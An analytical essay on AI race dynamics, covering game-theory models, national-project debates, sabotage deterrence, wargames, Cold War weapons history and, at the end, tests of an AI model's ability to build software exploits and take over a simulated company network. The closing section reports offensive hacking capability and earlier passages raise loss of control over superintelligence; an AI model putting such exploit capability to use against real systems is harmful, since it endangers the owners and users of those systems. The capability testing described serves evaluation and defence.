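Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real situation is a trust dilemma in which states need very little trust to cooperate. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They therefore say that treaty inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

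The payoffs are based on what people who want to race believe, accepted for the sake of argument: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care most about their own survival. But a lead can only be decisive if AI improves very fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up or step in, and very fast improvement leaves the least time to work out how to control it. A system that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Even if the Americans kept control of it, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup more likely.

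### The assumptions that decide it

In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman claim that the prize, A − B, and the catastrophe, c, grow together. RAND treats them as independent and leaves a link between them to future work. The link is plausible, but it isn't enough for Katzke and Futerman's argument, because the game stays the same if the prize and the catastrophe both become ten times larger. Their argument works only if the catastrophe grows faster than the prize, which their payoffs assume.

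Much depends on how bad losing would be. Katzke and Futerman give an example where the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government with those beliefs would build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, and so would a belief that extinction is much worse than defeat.

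Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for that belief. Two states choose to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause with full safety, and the catastrophe can cost more than winning is worth. Four situations come out of this:

- If the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does.
- If they fear it too little, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
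- In between, there can be a trust dilemma.
- There can also be a lopsided case in which the leader would rather pause but the state behind sees a chance to overtake it and keeps going.

That last case is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to build a lead and then use it to work on safety, because China might catch up during the pause. In the model, a pause is also easier when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can redo the calculation with other numbers.

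*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. RAND's model shows how this can happen. Once one country has accelerated, both suffer c whatever the other does, so the size of c no longer affects the other country's decision. A government that is sure its rival will race therefore has no reason to hold back, however much it fears the catastrophe.

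But this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. RAND's researchers say that the game would change if it did. In the example above, if a second racer added a loss of more than 16, a country would do better to stay careful even when its rival raced. Many of the worries about haste do suggest an extra loss, since each side would have less time to check its system. Whether that loss is large enough depends on how AI fails, which game theory can't determine.

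RAND also assumes that both governments see the same risks. If Beijing thinks loss of control is likely and Washington thinks it is science fiction, Beijing faces a trust dilemma while Washington faces a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading the sceptical government that the risk is real would then help more than any treaty.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, collecting ordinary returns from AI along the way. A country that cheats can expect its rival to race from then on, which discourages cheating as long as many rounds remain. If AGI seems likely to arrive in the next round, the threat is a weak deterrent. Telling officials that AGI is a year or two away therefore makes cooperation harder, even if the forecast is wrong. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extended another RAND model to include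 existential risks that build up over time and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

The threat also works only if countries can detect cheating, so the RAND researchers, like Katzke and Futerman, want ways for governments to verify what their rivals are doing. The information that makes races more dangerous in Armstrong's model is about how capable rivals are, whereas a treaty inspector wants to know whether a rival is keeping a promise. But an inspection usually reveals some of both, and governments often refuse arms control for that reason. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence might be an exception, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see anyway. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computation.

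### One Western project or several

These models treat each country as a single player, but the United States has several competing AI companies. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asked what would change if Western governments merged them. They expected this to reduce domestic racing, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Companies also compete in useful ways, by looking for faults in one another's systems or publishing safety research to appear more responsible.

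They couldn't tell how a merger would affect the race with China. Pooling all the West's chips would speed up the American effort and might give it a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips come from. A large government project would be more bureaucratic and might have fewer new ideas. And politicians who had persuaded voters to support the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause, even with a long lead.

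The effect of a merger on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep AI models from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try.

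Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about how a single project would affect power. It would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and it would be closer to the president. They accept that lawmakers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but they doubt that these would last, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

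Their guess that a merger would be harmful on balance depends partly on their belief that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent, and thought competition between American companies caused much of that risk, could accept almost all of their analysis and still want the merger. They also say that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen, so a decision for or against "a Manhattan Project" settles less than it appears to.

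### The threat of sabotage

A rival that is losing a race can speed up, give up or attack the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warns that a state bidding for an AI monopoly should expect its rivals to attack. They could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and eventually bomb data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI on the grounds that China would see it and respond.

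Katzke and Futerman argue similarly that if superintelligence would let its owner disable other countries' nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed rival has a strong motive to destroy the project before it finishes. They see three ways the state building it could avoid an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race. The state might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. Good security makes the problem worse, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack the project.

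Critics of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that the threat would deter rivals. Analysts at RAND objected to the nuclear comparison because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while this strategy would require a government to strike first at a programme that hasn't harmed anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, argued that governments couldn't tell when a rival was about to cross the line, since AI progress is gradual and hard to observe from outside. A threat that depends on such a judgement might fail to deter, or might start a war over a false alarm.

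The argument also applies to private companies. A company on the verge of superintelligence would give China the same reason to attack, because the motive comes from what the system could do. A national project would probably be easier to see and harder to mistake for a business, and it would be evidence of the government's intentions, so the type of project affects how soon a rival acts.

### People in the roles

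Simulation games let players do things that a modeller wouldn't think of. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. On each turn, each team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, and a facilitator works out what happens. Players who reach the most advanced level of AI roll dice to see whether it is safe.

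*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) summarises what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI or AI policy or were training to. Races between technology companies developed almost every time research was public. Companies that were close to the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted, and fighting never improved the outcome.

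The few games that produced an agreement to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly were not much more encouraging. The facilitator asked each party in private whether it would keep its word, and at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, spent years of game time building trust, and signed a treaty with serious verification, but even these usually depended on chance.

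Governments in the game tried to take over companies in a large minority of games, mostly near the end, and Chinese teams found it easier than American ones. Facilitators thought that building up armies was less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because military build-ups are easier to see. If so, openness about military strength calmed the players, whereas in Armstrong's model knowing a rival's capability makes everyone less careful.

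The game is limited evidence about how a real race would go. The facilitators designed it, ran it and wrote the paper, and they drew on written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Some findings follow directly from the rules. Nationalising a company was harder for American players because facilitators made them pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The players' own choices are better evidence, especially the cheating and the attacks, because the rules didn't require either. But the players were bargaining for an afternoon with no real country at stake, and five of the groups came from conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI already.

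A moderator's assumptions can shape a game during play. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team cut off all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator may well be right, but playing the game didn't provide evidence for that belief.

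### A race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested racing under stricter conditions. They recruited 338 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

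The data didn't support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent played Unsafe about as often as people facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the other nearly doubled the odds that the first would play Unsafe next.

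The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had just played Safe against a Safe rival were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with being ahead associated with taking more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these associations were found after the fact and don't show that one round's move caused the next.

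The experiment also leaves out the most important feature of Armstrong's and RAND's models, which is that a disaster hurts everyone. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe, so mutual recklessness wasn't a bad result until a setback came. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't separate the effect of competition on risk-taking from the effect of the higher pay for Unsafe moves. It does support the narrower idea that people match a rival's recklessness, as expected in both kinds of dilemma once trust has gone.

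## What the nuclear, missile and biological weapons programmes show

Models of a race can be used to work out what follows if a rival would carry on regardless, but finding out how often rivals did so takes historical evidence. The best evidence comes from the weapons programmes of the twentieth century, because archives on several sides have opened and historians can compare what each government feared with what its rival was doing. The four questions about AI, on appearance, timing, form and use, also apply to these weapons.

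### The atomic bomb

In January 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Physicists everywhere could read the paper, and many saw that a chain of such splittings might make a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes closely parallel work in Britain and the Soviet Union. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published a paper on how to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used it to calculate that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton started from the same paper and calculated ten kilograms. Peierls wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to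 publish the paper.

The technology view is right about the idea of the bomb, which no government could have kept to itself after 1939. But four governments with good physicists made different decisions about building one.

A British committee reported in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, and Churchill approved a project. The Americans saw the report that summer, and in October Roosevelt told his adviser Vannevar Bush to go ahead. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. In Germany, the armaments minister Albert Speer met the nuclear physicists in June 1942. Their leader, Werner Heisenberg, was sceptical. The Germans then abandoned the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'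 *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) adds that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that arms factories needed the materials and workers.

Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg understood the physics and hid it or got it wrong. Holloway mentions a middle position, that he never cared enough to work it out. The Deutsches Museum finds that his wartime conduct doesn't look like an attempt to prevent all nuclear weapons. Whatever his reasons, Germany didn't try to build a bomb on any serious scale, even though Hahn had discovered fission there.

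The American atomic bomb project continued after its original reason had gone. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a Nazi bomb. The United States sent investigators to Europe in 1943, and by 1944, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the evidence was clear that Germany had got no further than preliminary research. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to resign when he heard this. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which had no serious atomic programme, so the use of the weapon had little to do with the fear that had led many scientists to build it.

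### How the American project hurried the Soviet one

Espionage is the best-known link between the two projects, though it had little effect at first. The British report reached Moscow in October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. According to The New York Review of Books, a Soviet physicist also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, concluded that a secret project must exist, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

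The later intelligence was much more useful. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to study, so they learned from the spy Klaus Fuchs that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

Hiroshima probably mattered at least as much to the Soviet project as Fuchs's reports. In early 1945, when the reports were already coming in, the project employed at most about a thousand people, and in May its leaders asked for another 400. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on it, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the stolen information, but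 more slowly, and that they would also have lacked the challenge of Hiroshima.

Haydn Belfield, who ranked the different kinds of AI project, suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He doubts that the United States would have spent so much on a bomb in peacetime. If nobody had built one until the mid-1950s, Stalin would have been dead, and governments might have found it easier to agree on international control. Both the length of the delay and its effect on diplomacy are guesses, and Britain had already decided to build a bomb for its own reasons. Still, the American project almost certainly had more effect on when the bomb was built than on whether it would ever exist.

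American officials did badly at predicting when the Soviets would get the bomb. In their first intelligence estimate, from October 1946 and quoted in a CIA history, they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had run one of the Manhattan Project's laboratories, as saying in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. They tested one in August 1949.

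The physicist Herbert York recalled in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that, at the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. York thought that most officials and members of Congress had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and that the test didn't fit their picture of a backward country. The Soviet leaders were disappointed that the bomb had taken so long, because Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had promised them one in 1947.

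### The states that stopped short

Many countries have since had technology that can produce material for a bomb. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which comes from enrichment plants, or plutonium, which comes from reprocessing used reactor fuel. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that had at least one of these technologies between 1939 and 2012. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons: the nine that have them now, and South Africa, which gave them up. The other 21, about two thirds of the 31, never built one.

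Some of the 21 are weak examples of restraint. A few had only small experimental plants. Iraq wanted a bomb and lost its programme to war, and other governments gave up under foreign pressure. Several are under American protection, which gives them part of the benefit of a bomb without having one. But some of the 21 are very capable. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that could build a bomb quickly, and says that few, if any, foreign observers think they are trying to.

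Eighty years after Hiroshima, most states that could have acquired nuclear weapons haven't. This counts against a strong reading of Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition forces every state to adopt what its rivals have. Competition did drive the Soviet Union to match the United States, but elsewhere alliances and treaties changed what states had to do to compete.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of hydrogen isotopes. Designers can make it larger by adding more fuel, so its power has no natural limit. The physicist Edward Teller, its leading advocate, had taken the technology view by October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it.

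After the Soviet test of 1949, Teller and his allies pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, and all eight members who met that October opposed the programme. Yet they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though nobody could be sure a design would work without building and detonating it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

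Six members wanted the United States to renounce the bomb without conditions. They thought it might become a weapon of genocide, and they doubted that American work on it would deter the Soviet Union. If the Soviets built and used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and I. I. Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They believed that even without inspectors, the United States would probably detect a rival's test.

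The committee's report opposed the hydrogen bomb but asked for more fissile material and more atomic weapons suited to the battlefield. It also supported an experiment in using a little fusion fuel to boost an ordinary atomic bomb. The committee's opponents replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, and that without one the United States would be a second-class power at best. President Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950.

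York later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example and kept working, and that its first large explosion involving some fusion, in August 1953, would have shocked the United States into a crash programme. He counted a design as a superbomb only if a small atomic explosion sets off an arbitrarily large fusion one.

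| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have been a few months apart. The United States would have had more factories and a 500-kiloton atomic bomb to fall back on, so York thought the risk was small. In the best case, the superbomb would have come late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, to make a deal about it. York thought the chance of that was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

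Soviet records have since made it possible to test parts of this. The Independent's review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* concluded that the book shows the idea of halting the arms race was hollow, because Soviet research was advancing under its own momentum. There is good evidence for that momentum. Andrei Sakharov's design for the bomb of August 1953 was his own, and in the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists had already recommended going ahead.

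But Beria did not act on their recommendation until Truman announced the American programme. He then asked for draft orders at once, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. Beria wrote in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy would have it. The research was already proceeding independently, but the crash programme was a response to Truman's.

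York was wrong to suppose that fallout from the first American superbomb, code-named Mike, had shown Soviet designers that a better method existed. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that they learned nothing of interest from Mike, and until early 1954 they kept working on a design that led nowhere. The American Bravo test that March was so powerful that they gave up the old design and soon found a better one. York's conclusion still holds, because the United States wouldn't have been ready to test Bravo in 1954 if it hadn't built Mike in 1952.

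A pledge would probably not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but American restraint would probably have delayed it by some years. Advocates of a crash programme tended not to distinguish between stopping the Soviet bomb and delaying it.

### Races with nobody in the other lane

Truman's advisers faced a real rival, but in the late 1950s American experts became wrongly convinced that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, which would let it destroy American bombers on the ground. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps sooner, and thousands later in the decade. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

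Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in those years, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been working on an illusion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American effort mainly hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. It also describes how officials sidelined army and navy experts who doubted the missile gap and kept the real numbers secret for years.

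Belfield compares this "missile gap" to the fear of a Nazi bomb. In both cases brilliant and sincere people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had in fact decided not to race. He also cites the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American estimates ran to hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers but the Soviet Union had about thirty of the type in question. He draws three lessons for anyone tempted by a sprint to AGI. They should find out whether the rival is really racing, be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and, if they are experts the project can't do without, not give up that power easily.

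Given what they knew, the physicists of 1939 were arguably right to press for a bomb. The trouble came later, when the project continued despite better information.

Belfield picked cases in which the fear turned out to be false, so they can't be used to estimate how often such fears are false. He acknowledges mistakes in the other direction, including the American belief that the Soviet bomb was a decade away. The intelligence system that made this mistake also overestimated Soviet missiles. His cases do show that well-informed people's sincere belief in a race is poor evidence that one exists, and much of the argument for a national AGI project rests on such belief.

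### Who wanted missiles to be accurate

Missiles also show how a weapon's form affects what it can be used for. A common measure of a warhead's power to destroy a hardened target, such as an underground missile silo, is Y^(2/3)/d², where Y is the explosive yield and d is the typical distance by which it misses. Halving d multiplies the result by four, and getting the same gain from yield alone would take an eightfold increase. An inaccurate missile can still destroy a city, which is enough for retaliation, but an accurate one can destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, which makes striking first more tempting for both sides.

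In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that missiles did not become more accurate simply because technology improves. He traced the history of inertial guidance, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a missile's position without any outside signal. In the late 1940s some eminent physicists thought the method couldn't work over long distances, but Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept developing it with military money.

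Inertial guidance then developed along three paths because three kinds of customer wanted different things from the same basic technology. The US Air Force wanted to hit Soviet military targets and kept asking for more accuracy. The managers of the navy's first submarine missile, Polaris, had to threaten cities and wanted a working weapon soon, so they accepted much less accuracy. Airlines were satisfied once an airliner's calculated position drifted by no more than about a nautical mile for each hour of flight, and manufacturers then competed on reliability and cost instead.

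MacKenzie's account is the strongest historical support for the project view on the question of form. That support is limited because the navy eventually wanted accuracy too, as did the Soviet Union, so the institutions that chose it were also watching one another.

### Biological weapons after 1969

York could only imagine an American president giving up a weapon and waiting to see what the Soviet Union did, but this happened with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, and the United States closed its programme and destroyed its stocks. His advisers thought germs were unreliable as weapons and unnecessary for a country with a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that American research would teach poorer states to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

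The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, along with the United States and Britain. The treaty bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

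Soviet leaders seem to have believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the treaty too. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, has described how American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that secret weapons work was continuing. Belfield counts this as another mistaken race. In this case, the United States had publicly withdrawn from it.

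The Soviet response to the American renunciation of biological weapons is a problem for both views. The renunciation was the most complete act of restraint of the Cold War, yet the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, which counts against the expectation that one state's restraint will lead others to follow. Without inspectors, Soviet leaders could neither confirm that the Americans had stopped nor be caught continuing themselves. By then the Soviet programme also had laboratories, ministries and officers with an interest in keeping it going.

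The history of biological weapons also counts against the claim that dangerous weapons follow from scientific progress. The United States led the world in molecular biology during the 1970s and had no biological weapons, while the Soviet Union, whose biology was weaker, had tons of them. Both had access to the science, so the difference came from their governments' decisions. The United States gave up little through its restraint, because it could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb.

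### An earlier national project in AI

The United States has already run a national AI programme in response to a foreign one. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. American commentators warned that Japan would take over the computer industry. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a proposed budget of 600 million dollars over five years.

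DARPA promised the army a vehicle that drove itself across country, the air force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. To build them, the agency funded work at every level at once, from chips and parallel computers to programs for vision, speech and planning, and it expected advances at one level to lead to progress at the others.

In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman estimate the extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at about a billion dollars. The programme did not produce machine intelligence. In 1985 its self-driving vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and it was never close to working on a battlefield. In the late 1980s a new head of DARPA's computing office sharply cut AI funding, and the programme turned towards high-performance computing. It produced useful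 parallel computers and better speech recognition. During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, military planners used a scheduling program from DARPA's AI research to move troops and supplies.

The Japanese project ended in 1992 with working machines that few customers wanted, because ordinary processors had become so fast. So the Americans had again hurried to match a rival who wasn't about to win, though this time their hurry did little to reduce anyone's safety.

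Strategic Computing had a billion dollars and a foreign threat to motivate it, but it couldn't bring AI forward by decades. This fits Dafoe's point that the field had to wait for cheap computing, and it is evidence against the idea that a state can produce a technology just by wanting it enough. A national project today might not fail in the same way, because the method now works and more computing has reliably improved it. The Manhattan Project's timing makes it a better comparison for the 2020s, because it began after the discovery that made the weapon possible, whereas Strategic Computing began well before the equivalent discovery in AI.

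### How far the comparison carries

American officials have adopted the nuclear comparison. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Rebecca Gibbons notes in War on the Rocks. She thinks the analogy is useful where it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single people, but misleading in most other ways. A president who orders a nuclear launch causes deaths directly, within the hour, whereas any harm from an executive's decision to release a model comes through what other people later do with it.

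Gibbons also compares how governments protect nuclear weapons with how companies handle AI models. Armed forces guard nuclear weapons to keep them safe, secure and under control, which the Pentagon calls "surety". AI companies make their money by spreading their models as widely and quickly as they can. She argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same protection as nuclear weapons, but she isn't sure anyone could now provide it.

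Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in having a threshold. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that a state either has them or doesn't, and that even a crude weapon changes that state's position in the world, while the strategic value of AI grows by degrees. The threshold also made nuclear programmes easier to watch. The United States detected the Soviet test of 1949 from its radioactive debris, using a network it had only just finished building, and the Soviet government said nothing about the explosion until Truman announced it. Fermi and Rabi were relying on that kind of detection when they proposed a pledge.

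AI progress gives outsiders much less to detect than a nuclear programme does, as critics of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pointed out, and bluffing is easier. Missy Cummings, an AI researcher quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that states can fake progress in AI, and that rivals may spend heavily trying to copy something that doesn't exist. The missile gap, when the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it didn't have, may therefore be a closer precedent for AI than the bomb.

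The largest difference between the Manhattan Project and AI development is who does the building. A commentary in Mint calls the two polar opposites because the US government started the bomb project, ran it, and understood exactly what it was making. The last claim is too strong, since Oppenheimer's committee was unsure that any particular hydrogen bomb would work. But the government did decide whether the work happened. The historian Adam Tooze describes the Manhattan Project as the model of state-run industrial policy, and points out that the leading figures in AI are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential danger and asked for regulation of the pace of development, critics immediately suspected them of protecting their market.

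This changes what we can learn from the record of restraint. The 21 states without a bomb could stop short because nuclear electricity and nuclear warheads are separate products, and nobody sells warheads to the public. Making the weapon took a separate, deliberate government decision. With AI, the skill that finds flaws in software comes with the product that companies already sell, so a government doesn't avoid the capability just by declining to run a national project. It would have to restrain the companies as well. Truman and Nixon didn't face that problem because the programmes they were deciding about belonged to the state.

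## Tests of dangerous capabilities across different developers

If dangerous capabilities follow from general progress in AI, a developer should get them even without trying to, and its competitors should get them soon afterwards. Hacking is the best capability for testing both predictions because testers can measure it safely. An attack on a practice system either works or fails, and a program can check the result.

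### The skills of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and acting without supervision. We would expect this if the destructive potential of AI comes from the technology. But outsiders can't inspect the training to verify Anthropic's claim. Even without security exercises, a model trained on enormous quantities of public text and code will have been trained on a good deal of material about computer security.

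The public tests available in April were too easy to measure what Mythos Preview could do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes two harder tests that university researchers produced within weeks. ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives the flawed software and its repair, and must build a working attack. A program then checks which of 16 abilities the attack achieves, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. Earlier tests mostly required only showing that a flaw existed, which doesn't prove that anyone could do harm with it.

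Mythos Preview managed to run its own code by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the same standard software, and only one other model did it with special software of its own, on two flaws.

ExploitGym, led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers a broader set of 898 repaired flaws in open-source programs, the same part of Chrome, and the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn them into an attack that retrieves a hidden code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, succeeded on 15.

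Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, though the makers of ExploitBench checked the transcripts. Both tests give the model a flaw that others have already found, and the testers turned off some standard protections in the main version of ExploitGym. The scores therefore overstate how easily the model could attack a well-maintained system, but they show a very large jump between two models from one company.

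### OpenAI arrives within weeks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models from many developers since 2023, which provides a check on what the companies report. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an intruder must complete 32 steps to take over about 20 machines. It estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

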